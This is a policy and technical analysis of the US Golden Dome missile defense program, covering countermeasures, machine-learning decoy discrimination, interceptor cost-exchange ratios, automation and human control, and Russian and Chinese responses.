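The salvo can also include decoys. Arthur and Samanta Roy describe a real first stage carrying dummy upper stages, which would cost less than a complete missile. It would look like a real missile at 45 seconds, but the difference should be visible by 75 seconds, because the first stage has burned out and no second stage has ignited. So the sooner the defense fires, the more easily such a decoy can draw its interceptors. Stein and colleagues suggest that China could wear the constellation down by regularly launching sounding rockets with plumes like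 that of a DF-31 ICBM.

### Missiles that burn faster

An attacker can also offset faster decisions by building missiles with shorter burns. If a missile burned for 150 seconds instead of 180, the defense would lose all 30 seconds it had gained by automating the decision. Soviet designers planned shorter burns against SDI, and Russia reportedly designed its Topol-M ICBM to burn much faster than the earlier Topol, whose motors burn for 186 seconds.

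The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile burning for 100 seconds would have to be only about 5 percent heavier than a slower-burning one. A report to an early SDI panel put the payload lost to a 60-second burn at under 20 percent, or at most two warheads on a missile that could otherwise carry ten.

Faster software would not help against a missile that burns for only 60 seconds. Satellites might detect a fast-burning missile earlier because it climbs sooner. But even if the defense could fire 20 seconds after launch, the interceptor would have only 35 seconds to hit the missile 5 seconds before burnout. Accelerating at 15 times Earth's gravity, it would travel about 90 km in that time. The interceptors orbit at 300 km, and even a missile with a three-minute burn stops burning at about 200 km. A one-minute missile would burn out lower, so even an interceptor directly overhead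 could not reach it.

The attacker can also give each warhead its own small engine, as Russia plans to do with the Yars-M. Russia tested this design in 2017, and some analysts think China's new DF-61 uses it. It removes the extra time a defender might get from attacking the bus before it has released all its warheads, though it does not shorten the burn. In Wright's calculations, 30 extra seconds after burnout help the defender about as much as removing the decision time. With 30 seconds to decide, the extra time cuts the satellite's mass from 2,490 kg to 745 kg. But a missile can release its warheads within those 30 seconds, and warheads still on the bus are already moving fast enough to reach the United States.

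### Holes in the constellation

Faster decisions do not help if an attacker has already destroyed the satellites within reach of its launch site. In parts of Wright's evenly spaced layout, the attacker would have to destroy only one. Some companies propose satellites that dodge attacks, but Wright doubts that a large satellite could outmaneuver a small homing weapon.

Attackers can also disable satellites without hitting them. By 2019 Russia said it had deployed a laser called Peresvet with at least five mobile missile divisions, to blind satellites searching for the missiles. Stein and colleagues think such lasers could damage the interceptors' sensors as well. Jamming could cut the links that quick firing depends on, since one satellite may detect the missile and another attack it. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable satellites over a wide area, and US officials say Russia has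 been working on such a weapon. The explosion would also damage Russia's own satellites and those of other countries, which makes the weapon a last resort.

### Which side can move first

The American Physical Society panel expects that designing and building a space-based defense against North Korea would take a decade or more, and that a major expansion would take about as long. Developing a new fast-burning missile could also take a decade, but an attacker can start when the defense program does. The other countermeasures take less time. A country that already has several missiles can launch them together without building anything, and both Russia and China have tested anti-satellite weapons.

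The defender can adapt faster than the attacker only when its heavy interceptors are already in orbit and the attacker has few missiles. The Pentagon could then install faster software within months and nearly double the area each interceptor covers. The attacker would have to build more missiles or accept a weaker deterrent, and it could not shorten the burn of the missiles it already had. This advantage would last several years against North Korea, but it would make little difference against Russia or China, either of which could launch dozens of missiles from one area.

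## Decoys, interceptor assignment and the cost balance under AI

A missile that survives the boost phase releases its warheads and decoys. The defender then has 20 to 30 minutes, instead of seconds, to identify the warheads and divide a small stock of interceptors among them. Better software could help with both tasks, lowering D (decoys per warhead that the defender cannot rule out) and n (shots per object) in the cost-exchange formula.

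### What the sensors measure

A balloon decoy coasts through space alongside the warhead, so even perfect tracking of both for 20 minutes would show two nearly identical paths. Wright calls midcourse countermeasures an unsolved challenge after decades of work, for both ground- and space-based interceptors.

The defender therefore has to look for other differences. An object's radar cross section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar, rises and falls as the object turns. A warhead spins around its long axis so that it re-enters nose first, and it usually wobbles a little. How fast it wobbles depends on how its mass is distributed, so a hollow balloon of the same shape tends to wobble differently.

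A radar that uses a wide band of frequencies can also produce a range profile, a one-dimensional outline of the object along the radar's line of sight. With a band 1 GHz wide, the radar can separate features about 15 cm apart, enough to divide a two-meter warhead into 13 slices. US early-warning radars work between 420 and 450 MHz. That band is only 30 MHz wide, so they cannot separate features less than about 5 meters apart, and a warhead appears as a single echo.

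Infrared sensors can estimate an object's temperature by comparing its brightness at two wavelengths, and can track how that temperature changes. Suppose a half-kilogram balloon, two meters across with a shiny aluminum surface, radiates about 220 watts at room temperature. Without heat from the Sun or Earth, it would cool by more than 20°C in the first minute. A 300 kg warhead losing heat at the same rate would cool by about 1°C in 20 minutes.

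An attacker can hide this difference with a small heater. Running a 220-watt heater for 20 minutes takes about 73 watt-hours, roughly what a laptop battery holds. Putting the warhead inside a similar balloon would also hide its shape and much of its wobble.

The interceptor's own sensor resolves objects too late to help much. According to Wright, the sensor on the interceptors in Alaska has a 20 cm opening. At a wavelength of 10 micrometers, a sensor that size cannot resolve a two-meter object until it is about 33 km away. At a closing speed of 10 km/s, that leaves about three seconds before impact.

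A classifier is a program that combines these clues. Engineers train it on thousands of recorded or simulated signals, each labeled with the object that produced it, adjusting it until its answers match the labels. For a new object, it gives a probability for each type. Its advantage over hand-written rules is that it can use combinations of weak clues, such as a wobble that fits a warhead and a cooling rate that does not.

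### Results from 2025 and 2026

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Attention Model for Local and Global Feature Integration*, trained a neural network to identify objects from two seconds of simulated radar cross section measurements. They generated nine trajectories, each with seven objects of different shapes and wobbles, trained the network on six trajectories and tested it on the other three. It identified 97 percent of the samples correctly, but its accuracy fell when they added noise. The test used the same types of object as the training.

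If the same 3 percent error rate applied to warheads, the chance of identifying all ten in an attack would be about 74 percent. A real radar could watch for much longer than two seconds and average out random errors, but not errors caused by a decoy's resemblance to a warhead.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *3-D Feature Representation via Cross Attention for Space Target Recognition* that decoys now look identical to warheads, so radar cross section alone is a poor guide for telling them apart. Their network combines radar cross section with range profiles and with images showing how the echo's frequency changes as the object moves. This improved accuracy on a simulated set of 35 kinds of warheads, decoys and debris.

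Some decoys are electronic. A jammer on the missile can record a radar's pulse and send back delayed copies, which show up as extra targets. *Motion Characteristics-Based Target Maneuver Detection and Active Deception False Target Discrimination* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifying these by their motion. This is a more promising use of software than spotting balloons, because a real object coasting through space must follow a path set by gravity, while a false echo does not.

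Studies that use real radar measurements tend not to cover warheads. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (2026) used two sets of ship measurements. Classifiers given an estimate of the viewing angle did better than those without one, because a range profile changes a lot as the object turns. A missile defense radar can estimate its viewing angle from the trajectory, but the classifier would still need examples of each decoy from many angles. The THAAD radar in South Korea worries Chinese experts for a similar reason.

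The US military already uses machine learning for this job. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* describes an October 2025 notice about software for the early-warning radars. The software contains 37 algorithms and requires no changes to the radars. The agency wanted the next version to keep threat data in a separate file that its staff could update without the developer's help. The agency has secret recordings of American and foreign missile flights, so its classifiers may be much better than the published ones.

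### Decoys missing from the training data

The main objection to all these classifiers is the one Parnas raised about SDI's software, that the enemy chooses the decoys. A high score on seven or 35 known types is weak evidence that a classifier will recognize a new type designed to fool it.

Flight tests could reveal such failures, but few are held. The Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, which the United States built largely to tell warheads from decoys, tracked a live ICBM-type target for the first time in June 2025. According to DVIDS's *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*, the target flew more than 2,000 km off the Alaskan coast, and the engagement that followed was simulated. Wilkening found that a defense needs to track and identify each warhead with a probability of about 0.98 to have a good chance of stopping ten.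 To be 95 percent confident that a system reaches that figure, testers would need about 150 independent trials without a mistake. The United States has held 20 intercept tests of its long-range interceptors since 1999.

One test can include several objects, which adds data, but decoys released together are not independent trials. Outsiders also cannot easily check how good real decoys are. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* notes that histories of countermeasures are rare, probably because of secrecy.

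The attacker also has trouble testing its decoys, because it cannot fly them past American radars in secret and does not know what the classifier has learned to look for. If it tests them openly, American sensors can record them and engineers can add the recordings to the training data. If it holds its best decoys back, it has to trust that they will work the first time. This uncertainty might discourage a small nuclear state, but a cautious one could respond by releasing several types of decoy at once, so that at least one is likely to work.

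Engineers can also design a classifier to flag objects unlike anything in its training data, so that it doesn't dismiss an unfamiliar warhead as harmless. The defender then has to fire at every unfamiliar object. Suppose an attack includes ten warheads and 30 decoys, and the defender fires two interceptors at each object it cannot rule out. If the classifier rules out 90 percent of the decoys, 13 objects remain, and the defender needs 26 interceptors. If new decoys reduce that to 50 percent, 25 objects remain, and the defender needs 50 interceptors, more than the 44 it has.

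No classifier can tell apart objects that give the sensors identical signals. A defender could still try to disturb the objects and see how they respond, as SDI's planners hoped to do with particle beams, but that would take new hardware.

### Assigning interceptors

Once the defender has a list of likely warheads, it has to decide which interceptor to fire at each one. Operations researchers write this as a minimization problem:

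expected damage = Σ V_i · Π (1 − k_ij)^x_ij

V_i is the damage that warhead i would do, and k_ij is the chance that interceptor j destroys it. The variable x_ij is 1 if interceptor j fires at warhead i and 0 otherwise, and each interceptor can fire only once. The product is the chance that warhead i survives every shot, and the sum is the total expected damage from all the warheads.

Suppose a ship's interceptor has a 0.8 chance of hitting warhead A and a 0.7 chance of hitting warhead B, while one in Alaska has a 0.6 chance against A and cannot reach B. If the ship's crew fires at the warhead it is more likely to hit, both interceptors go to A, and the defense destroys 0.92 warheads on average. If the ship instead fires at B and leaves A to Alaska, the defense destroys 1.3 on average. Software that plans for all the interceptors together would choose the second option, but government auditors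 found that the Alaska system's software did not do this.

With 20 interceptors and ten warheads, there are 10^20 ways to give each interceptor a target. No known method is guaranteed to find the best assignment quickly in every large case, but approximate methods usually come close. The Eastport panel's estimate of a gain of about 20 percent for SDI suggests that better optimization alone may not help much. The assignment also depends on the estimates of k and the list of likely warheads, so errors in discrimination affect it too.

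Shoot-look-shoot, in which the defender waits to see whether a shot worked before firing the next, can save more. Suppose ten warheads approach, the defender has identified them all, and each interceptor has a 0.5 chance of a hit. Keeping leakage below 10 percent takes four shots per warhead.

| Tactic against ten warheads | Interceptors used on average | Warheads that 44 interceptors could handle on average |
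|---|---|---|
| Fire all four at once | 40 | 11 |
| Fire two, look, fire two more at survivors | 25 | about 17 |
| Fire one at a time, up to four | 18.75 | about 23 |

Leakage is 6.25 percent in every row. Some attacks would take more interceptors than the average, but in the second case 30 would be enough in 98 percent of attacks. The third tactic is unlikely to be possible against an ICBM, because the defender has to wait for the result of each shot and each interceptor takes several minutes to arrive. Two rounds are more realistic, and faster tracking and planning could allow a second round where there would otherwise be time for only one.

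The second look is useful only if the defender can tell whether the first shot worked. A collision in space leaves a cloud of fragments that may hide an intact warhead. If the software wrongly reported a kill after a quarter of failed first rounds, the defender would stop shooting too early, and leakage would rise from 6.25 percent to about 11 percent.

### The cost balance with better software

The cost-exchange ratio, R, was 16 with a kill probability of 0.5, three convincing decoys per warhead, and interceptors that cost as much as an added warhead. The table shows how R changes when software improves the defense and the attacker responds. At a kill probability of 0.8, shoot-look-shoot uses an average of 1.2 interceptors per object instead of 2.

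| Case | Kill probability | Decoys per warhead the defender cannot rule out | Interceptors per object | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Higher kill probability | 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Perfect discrimination as well | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shoot-look-shoot as well | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| New decoys that fool the classifier half the time | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Ten convincing balloons per warhead | 0.8 | 10 | 1.2 | 13.2 |

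In the best case, software cuts R from 16 to 1.2. But most of that gain comes from discrimination and kill probability, and the attacker can undo the improvement in discrimination. Ten decoy balloons, each weighing 2 kg with its heater, would together weigh less than a tenth as much as a 300 kg warhead.

The table treats decoys as free. If each decoy costs a fraction f of an added warhead, the ratio becomes:

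R = n(1 + D) / (1 + fD)

With three decoys and n = 2, R is 8 when decoys are free, 6.2 when each costs a tenth as much as a warhead, and 3.2 when each costs half as much. Decoys stop helping the attacker only when they cost as much as warheads, when R returns to 2. AI could therefore more realistically help the defender by making simple balloons useless and pushing the attacker toward heavier, more expensive decoys. No published study measures how much more they would cost.

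Even a defense that never misses needs one interceptor per warhead, so perfect software cannot bring R below the price of an interceptor divided by the price of an added warhead. The newest ground-based interceptor costs $111 million to buy, and Moric and colleagues estimate that an ICBM costs $42 million, so R cannot fall below about 2.6. With a kill probability of 0.8 and shoot-look-shoot, the defense would pass Nitze's test only if each interceptor cost less than $35 million.

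The Navy's SM-3, at $28.7 million, would pass the cost test if decoys never fooled the radars and the cost of the ships were left out. Moric and colleagues put it at $60 million with a share of the ship and its radar included, which would make the cost ratio R 1.7. If each enemy missile carried three warheads, the cost per warhead would fall to $14 million, and R would be about 2.5 even with the SM-3 at $28.7 million. AI therefore matters most for relatively cheap interceptors against single-warhead missiles, provided those interceptors are positioned to reach them.

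General Guetlein seems to agree that price is the main problem. In April 2026 he told senators that stopping ever more low-cost threats with a few multi-million-dollar interceptors was "economically untenable" in the long run (Guetlein 2026, *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein*). The program aims to turn the cost-exchange ratio in its favor with new technology that costs less per kill. The statement lists decoys among the threats but does not explain how Golden Dome would identify them.

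### When every shot fails together

All these figures assume that shots fail independently, but Golden Dome would connect its sensors and interceptors through shared software, so a single fault could make every shot fail.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a fault of this kind makes the defense useless on the day of an attack, and that otherwise each warhead faces two interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.8. Average leakage rises from 4 percent to 13.6 percent. The chance that every warhead in a ten-warhead attack gets through rises far more, from about one in 100 trillion if the shots are independent to one in ten with the shared fault.

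Shoot-look-shoot offers some protection, because if the first round misses everything, the defender learns that something is wrong. Operators might then switch to another radar or a simpler program for the second round. The defender gets no such warning if the classifier has labeled the warheads as decoys, because it doesn't fire at them.

The standard remedy is to use several programs built by different teams, but this works less well than one might hope because the programs can fail on the same cases. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version was very reliable over a million test cases, but different versions failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.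 Classifiers from different companies could have the same weakness if the companies train them on the same simulated decoys.

Gopalaswamy and Dant raise a related worry that a single provider of the software connecting sensors to interceptors would become a single point of failure and have leverage over the government. They want the Pentagon to specify open interfaces and hire a neutral contractor to integrate everyone's equipment. They also found that none of the awards so far pay for the rules that would connect sensors to interceptors, the models to rehearse them or the tests to prove them. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), though, the program's first large tests checked the command software and new links between sensors and weapons.

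### Automation and human control

On September 14, 2026, Guetlein said that control of Golden Dome can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerates. A month earlier, he had described a dial that would let operators choose how much to automate, "from none to fully automated," according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). AI is meant to combine data from military, commercial and allied sensors, pick the best weapon for each threat, and assess whether the shot worked.

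Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, argues that defending against massed attacks requires a system that decides without human input (Sherman, 2025). Slides from a Pentagon briefing for contractors, obtained by Defense One (2025), included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept." The outlet reports that the reason for using AI is that the system would face attacks larger than a dozen or so missiles from North Korea or Iran.

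That reason holds for very large attacks, but the defense may not have enough interceptors for them. If 400 objects approached over 20 minutes, a commander would have three seconds to approve each engagement. But with 64 interceptors and four shots per object, the United States could engage only 16 objects, which leaves 75 seconds for each. People therefore have time to approve every midcourse engagement that the planned ground-based force could carry out. The case for automation is much stronger in the boost phase, where waiting 30 seconds can more than double the number of satellites the defense needs.

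Pentagon policy does not settle how much autonomy a missile defense system should have. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not specify how much time or information they need. The 2023 version requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some human-supervised systems that defend a manned base or ship against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle manually. It is unclear whether this exemption covers a system that defends a whole country, or interceptors in orbit.

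*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that keeping a person in the loop can become a formality, because operators under time pressure tend to accept whatever the computer recommends. The group's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal decisions. It concedes that autonomy is valuable where decisions must be fast or communications fail, but warns that AI models are most fragile in the same conditions.

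Automating missile defense can be deadly, even though the targets are missiles rather than people. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and a Pentagon review found that crews had learned to trust the software. Failing to fire can also be deadly. Gopalaswamy and Dant recall the January 2024 attack on Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, where a drone arrived as a friendly one was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died.

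Both errors depend on the defense's threshold for firing, so the dial would need to control that threshold as well as who authorizes firing. In peacetime, a high threshold makes sense because a false alarm could mean firing at a space launch. During a nuclear attack, missing a warhead is far worse than wasting an interceptor, unless that leaves no interceptors for the remaining warheads.

Guetlein describes operators choosing the setting but does not explain what would justify changing it. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system may then carry out alone, and what happens if an adversary learns what triggers the switch. An attacker who knew that a large salvo turned on full automation could launch cheap rockets first, then send decoys designed to fool the software.

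They recommend writing the rules in advance and rehearsing them. They cite Israel's civil defense warnings, which go out within seconds of a radar detection without a person approving each one. The comparison is useful but generous, because a false siren does much less harm than a false interception. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* adds that software following rules written months earlier may act before any accountable official can reconstruct what it did.

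Another model comes from the Navy's Aegis ships, where the captain can turn on a mode in which the software fires without a separate command for each shot, and can turn it off again. Under this model, a Golden Dome commander would approve the defense against a particular attack once, and the software would choose the shots, matching interceptors to warheads. A person would remain responsible for judging whether the attack is real, which people can do in midcourse. This would not help with decoys, since the commander would depend on the same classifier as the software.

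## Russian and Chinese responses since 2025, and what AI changes in them

Russia and China objected to Golden Dome within months of Trump's order, but nearly every weapon they have tested or deployed since was already in development when he signed it.

### What they have said and done

In a joint statement issued in Moscow on May 8, 2025, Xi and Putin called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" and accused Washington of denying that offensive and defensive weapons are linked (Chinese foreign ministry, *JOINT STATEMENT by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation*, 2025). They feared that the United States would destroy most of a rival's missiles on the ground, then use its defenses against a "radically weakened retaliatory strike." Liang notes that the two countries had raised missile defense only briefly in a 2019 statement (*China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense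 Critique*, 2025).

Russia and China repeated the complaint on May 20, 2026, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026). That day Russia released footage of troops delivering nuclear warheads to mobile missile launchers during an exercise.

Such statements are weak evidence of motive because governments write them for foreign readers. In the 2025 text, Golden Dome is one grievance among several, alongside long complaints about American missiles near the two countries' borders and about US alliances.

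The table lists the main steps since January 2025 and when each began.

| Step | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Burevestnik and Poseidon tests | October 2025 | Russia announced both weapons in 2018 |
| End of New START | February 2026 | Putin had suspended Russia's participation in 2023 |
| Sarmat test, then signs of loading at a silo | May and June 2026 | Development began around 2011 |
| Full-range flight of a Chinese submarine missile | July 2026 | Probably the JL-2, an older missile that China is replacing |
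| Reported Russian plan for a nuclear weapon in orbit | November 2026 | Reports of the project date from February 2024 |
| Chinese silo loading and warhead production | Continuing | Silo construction began in 2020 |

None of these steps is good evidence of a reaction to Golden Dome, and CSIS cites the earlier buildups in defending the program. But the CIA estimated in 1987 that even a modified weapon takes three to five years to enter service. At that pace, new hardware built in response to Golden Dome would appear between 2028 and 2030, so its absence after less than two years doesn't show that Russia and China are indifferent.

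Russia could respond faster by putting stored warheads on its existing missiles. In November 2026, Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego, physicists who study missile defense, still described this as a future possibility. They argue in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026) that rivals will react to a program with a huge budget and an ambitious goal whether or not it works.

*What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) describes German intelligence reports that Russia could put a nuclear weapon in orbit within two months, which the Kremlin denies. Such a weapon would be effective against thousands of orbiting interceptors. It would also threaten the commercial satellites that Ukraine's forces use, so Russia had a motive for it before Golden Dome existed.

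Chinese military researchers have also studied nuclear explosions in space, including in a 2022 simulation cited in *Golden Dome for America and its Impact on Nuclear Strategic Stability* (Ayala Arboleda and Sooi, 2026). The paper summarizes webinars with missile defense specialists in late 2025. Speakers said Golden Dome had vindicated pessimists in Russia who had expected American weapons in orbit since SDI, and that Russia had been preparing countermeasures to such weapons for decades. They also thought China might build its own orbital missile defense, perhaps with Russian help.

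### The end of New START and the talks since

New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no legal limit on their long-range nuclear forces. Apart from gaps between treaties, this had not happened since 1972. Putin had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two countries negotiated, but Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China.

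China's buildup explains the American refusal of an extension better than missile defense does. American critics of an extension argued that the United States needed to be free to respond to China. This is also an action-reaction chain, but one in which one side's offensive weapons prompt the other's. In July 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Washington had chosen an arms race, according to the newspaper Vedomosti.

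The United States, Russia and China disagree about what to negotiate. Trump wants a deal that includes China. Russia wants to count NATO's combined arsenals, according to *El mundo lleva meses en un vacío nuclear* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet RT en Español. China refuses to discuss reductions because it has just over 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each. It took that position well before Golden Dome. In October, Ryabkov told reporters that Russia saw no basis for resuming arms control talks with the United States, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported.

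Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, 2026. They agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable for the dialogue and did not mention talks on reducing weapons. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, points out that five nuclear states, including these three, have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Trump also met Xi and Putin separately, and said that he and Xi agreed on the value of guardrails for AI.

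### Software that rivals cannot count

The ABM Treaty limited things that satellites could photograph, such as launchers and large radars. With some exceptions, neither country could deploy a phased-array radar outside the permitted locations if its average power in watts times its antenna area in square meters exceeded three million. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

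A rival cannot tell from photographs how well a program identifies decoys. The table shows how much this matters for the 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, using the hit rates and tactics from the earlier cost calculations. The last column gives the number of single-warhead missiles a rival would need so that, after a first strike destroyed 90 percent of them, the survivors would use up all 44 interceptors.

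| What the rival assumes | Interceptors per warhead | Warheads that 44 interceptors could engage | Missiles the rival needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of 0.5, and the software cannot rule out three decoys per warhead | 16 | about 3 | about 30 |
| Hit rate of 0.5, and the software rules out every decoy | 4 | 11 | 110 |
| Hit rate of 0.8, no decoy problem, and the defender checks the result of each shot | 1.2 | about 37 | about 370 |

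The silos would look the same in all three cases. A cautious planner would lean toward the bottom row, because wasting money on too many missiles is better than risking the country's second-strike capability by building too few.

There is some evidence that Chinese experts assume the worst. Speakers at the webinars said that prominent Chinese specialists had sincerely argued in 2016 and 2017 that the THAAD radar in South Korea could tell Chinese warheads from decoys. Others simulated an attack in which SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites intercepted hundreds of Chinese ICBMs. The speakers thought both fears were exaggerated. This is clearer for Starlink, whose satellites have weak thrusters meant for slow changes of orbit, than for THAAD, since a radar that sees decoys from behind might notice a difference. The speakers also said that tighter political control has left Chinese experts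 less room to correct such mistakes.

Some Chinese observers wonder whether Golden Dome is partly a trick to make China waste money on countermeasures. If Beijing believed this, secrecy about the system could also lead it to build less. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Golden Dome and a New Kind of Nuclear Arms Race* suggests that Beijing's safest course is to plan for something between a bad outcome and the worst one.

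AI adds to the old problem of overestimating a rival's missile defenses. In the 1960s American planners assigned 200 warheads to Soviet sites near Tallinn that turned out to be for shooting down aircraft. But hardware limits how bad the worst case can be. An interceptor with one kill vehicle can destroy only one object, so 44 of them can stop at most 44 warheads, however good the software is. A rival that lost 90 percent of its missiles in a first strike would need 440, not thousands, to have one left for each interceptor.

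### Improving a defense in months

Software could also leave rivals less time to react. Under the ABM Treaty, each country expected years of warning if the other started building a nationwide defense, because large radars take years to build. Upgrading the software on hardware already in place could shrink that warning to months. Faster software could nearly double the area covered by a heavy orbiting interceptor, and a rival might learn of the change only from a test, or not at all.

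A rival that cannot react in time to a missile defense upgrade has to build its margin of safety in advance. Historians would then find it harder to prove that the upgrade caused the buildup, because the buildup would come first. The buildup would also be harder to reverse, since a government that has paid for missile factories and silos rarely abandons them when the upgrade it feared never comes.

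Russia and China both have reserves, which narrow the gap between months and years. Russia can load stored warheads, and China could fill its empty desert silos, which may number up to about 220, as fast as it can make missiles. North Korea has smaller reserves, so a sudden improvement in American software would hurt it most.

The quickest response for Russia or China is to launch on warning, so that the defense faces their whole force. That requires no new missiles, so it would harm arms race stability little but crisis stability a lot. Lamb and Grego warn that boost-phase defenses would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes. Orbiting interceptors have to fire within a minute or so of a launch, and a rival that launches on warning has perhaps 20 minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. The faster each side acted, the less time the other would have to discover an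 error.

### AI for the attacker

The attacker's problems are in some ways better suited to AI than the defender's. To design a decoy, engineers could measure their own warheads and balloons with radar, train a classifier on the results, and adjust the balloon's shape, coating and spin until the classifier could no longer tell it from a warhead. An American classifier might still tell them apart, but inputs designed to fool one trained model often fool others trained on similar data. The attacker could also do most of this work indoors, where American sensors cannot record it.

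Planning a salvo requires little AI, since an ordinary computer can find when the fewest interceptors are within reach. If interceptor satellites were scattered at random and two were in range on average, none would be in range about 14 percent of the time. Spacing the satellites evenly would shrink those gaps.

AI could also help warheads and gliders decide when to turn. Ayala Arboleda and Sooi cite a rule of thumb that an interceptor needs about three times the acceleration of its target, so a glider that can turn at 5 g calls for an interceptor capable of about 15 g. But turning reduces a warhead's or glider's speed and range, and software can only choose a better moment to do it. Gliders also can't rely on cheap decoys, because most would burn up in the atmosphere and those that would survive cost almost as much as the glider. If defenders got better at telling warheads from decoys and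 an attacker switched from balloon decoys to gliders in response, the defender would face fewer objects per warhead but would need new interceptors to reach them.

AI may help the attacker most in attacks on the defense's networks, because one flaw in Golden Dome's shared software could affect the whole system. AI that finds software flaws helps both sides, and which side gains more depends on how hard each looks for them.

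### Does more spending help the defender in the end?

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied what happens in that kind of contest when both sides increase their investment together. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, growth in investment favors the attacker at low levels and the defender at high levels.

The software case is the easier one to see with numbers. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p, which rises with spending. The attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has not fixed, which on average is:

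usable flaws = 100 · p · (1 − p)

At p = 0.1 there are 9 usable flaws. At p = 0.5 there are 25, so the extra effort on both sides has helped the attacker. At p = 0.9 there are 9 again, and at 0.99 only about one. The defender eventually wins because the program has a limited number of flaws. Ground invasions are also limited, because the attacker has room for only so many troops at any one place. A small defending army leaves gaps in a long front that the attacker can find, but a large one can hold the whole front.

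Orbiting interceptors resemble only the first half of this pattern. A small constellation leaves gaps, so the defender has to buy thousands of satellites before it can count on stopping even one missile. The second half doesn't apply because nothing comparable limits how many missiles an attacker can launch at once. China's field at Yumen alone has 120 silos, and each missile added to a salvo requires hundreds more satellites.

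Ground-based interceptors are a simpler example of the same thing. Suppose both sides spend $4.2 billion, every interceptor hits, and no decoy fools the defense. The attacker buys 100 missiles at $42 million each and the defender buys 38 interceptors at $111 million each, so 62 warheads get through. If both sides spend ten times as much, the defense stops the same share, but about 620 warheads get through and the damage is much greater.

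More spending on both sides therefore increases the advantage of whichever side has the lower costs. In Ukraine, where an interceptor drone costs less than a Shahed, higher spending favors the defender. Against ICBMs, it favors the attacker until interceptors become cheap enough. The defense's own software is an exception and fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model well. A defender that used AI heavily enough to fix almost every flaw before a crisis began could gain the advantage.

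### Could far more capable AI end mutual vulnerability?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. He imagined sensors that find submarines and mobile missiles, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

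In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to sole control of superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage its AI projects before it succeeded. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If they are right, rivals might respond to a future missile defense by attacking data centers instead of building more missiles.

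Aschenbrenner's factories challenge the case against missile defense more seriously than better decoy recognition does, because a defender with enough interceptors could shoot at everything. Suppose Russia launched 1,550 warheads, each with ten convincing balloons, for about 17,000 objects. If each interceptor had an 80% chance of hitting, the defender could fire two at each object, check the results, and fire three more at whatever survived. That would take about 36,000 interceptors and let through half a warhead on average. At today's $111 million each, the interceptors would cost $4 trillion. To fit within the Pentagon's $185 billion for Golden Dome, the price would have to fall to about $5 million each.

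A $5 million interceptor is physically possible, so objections based on today's prices do not refute Aschenbrenner. But the calculation assumes that the defense can see through the debris of the first round, that no shared fault disables it, and that Russia builds nothing more in the meantime. The last assumption is the weakest, because Russia could see the factories, silos and tens of thousands of interceptors from space and respond with cheaper decoy balloons long before the defense was ready. If Russia had robot factories of its own, its missiles would get cheaper too.

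In their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered whether AI could let a country find and destroy its rival's nuclear forces, disable the systems that command them, or intercept any surviving missiles. They thought each would be very difficult, because the attacker would need near-perfect success against every part of the rival's force at the same time, and the rival would adapt. They also warned that fear of such a breakthrough could itself drive states to expand their arsenals.

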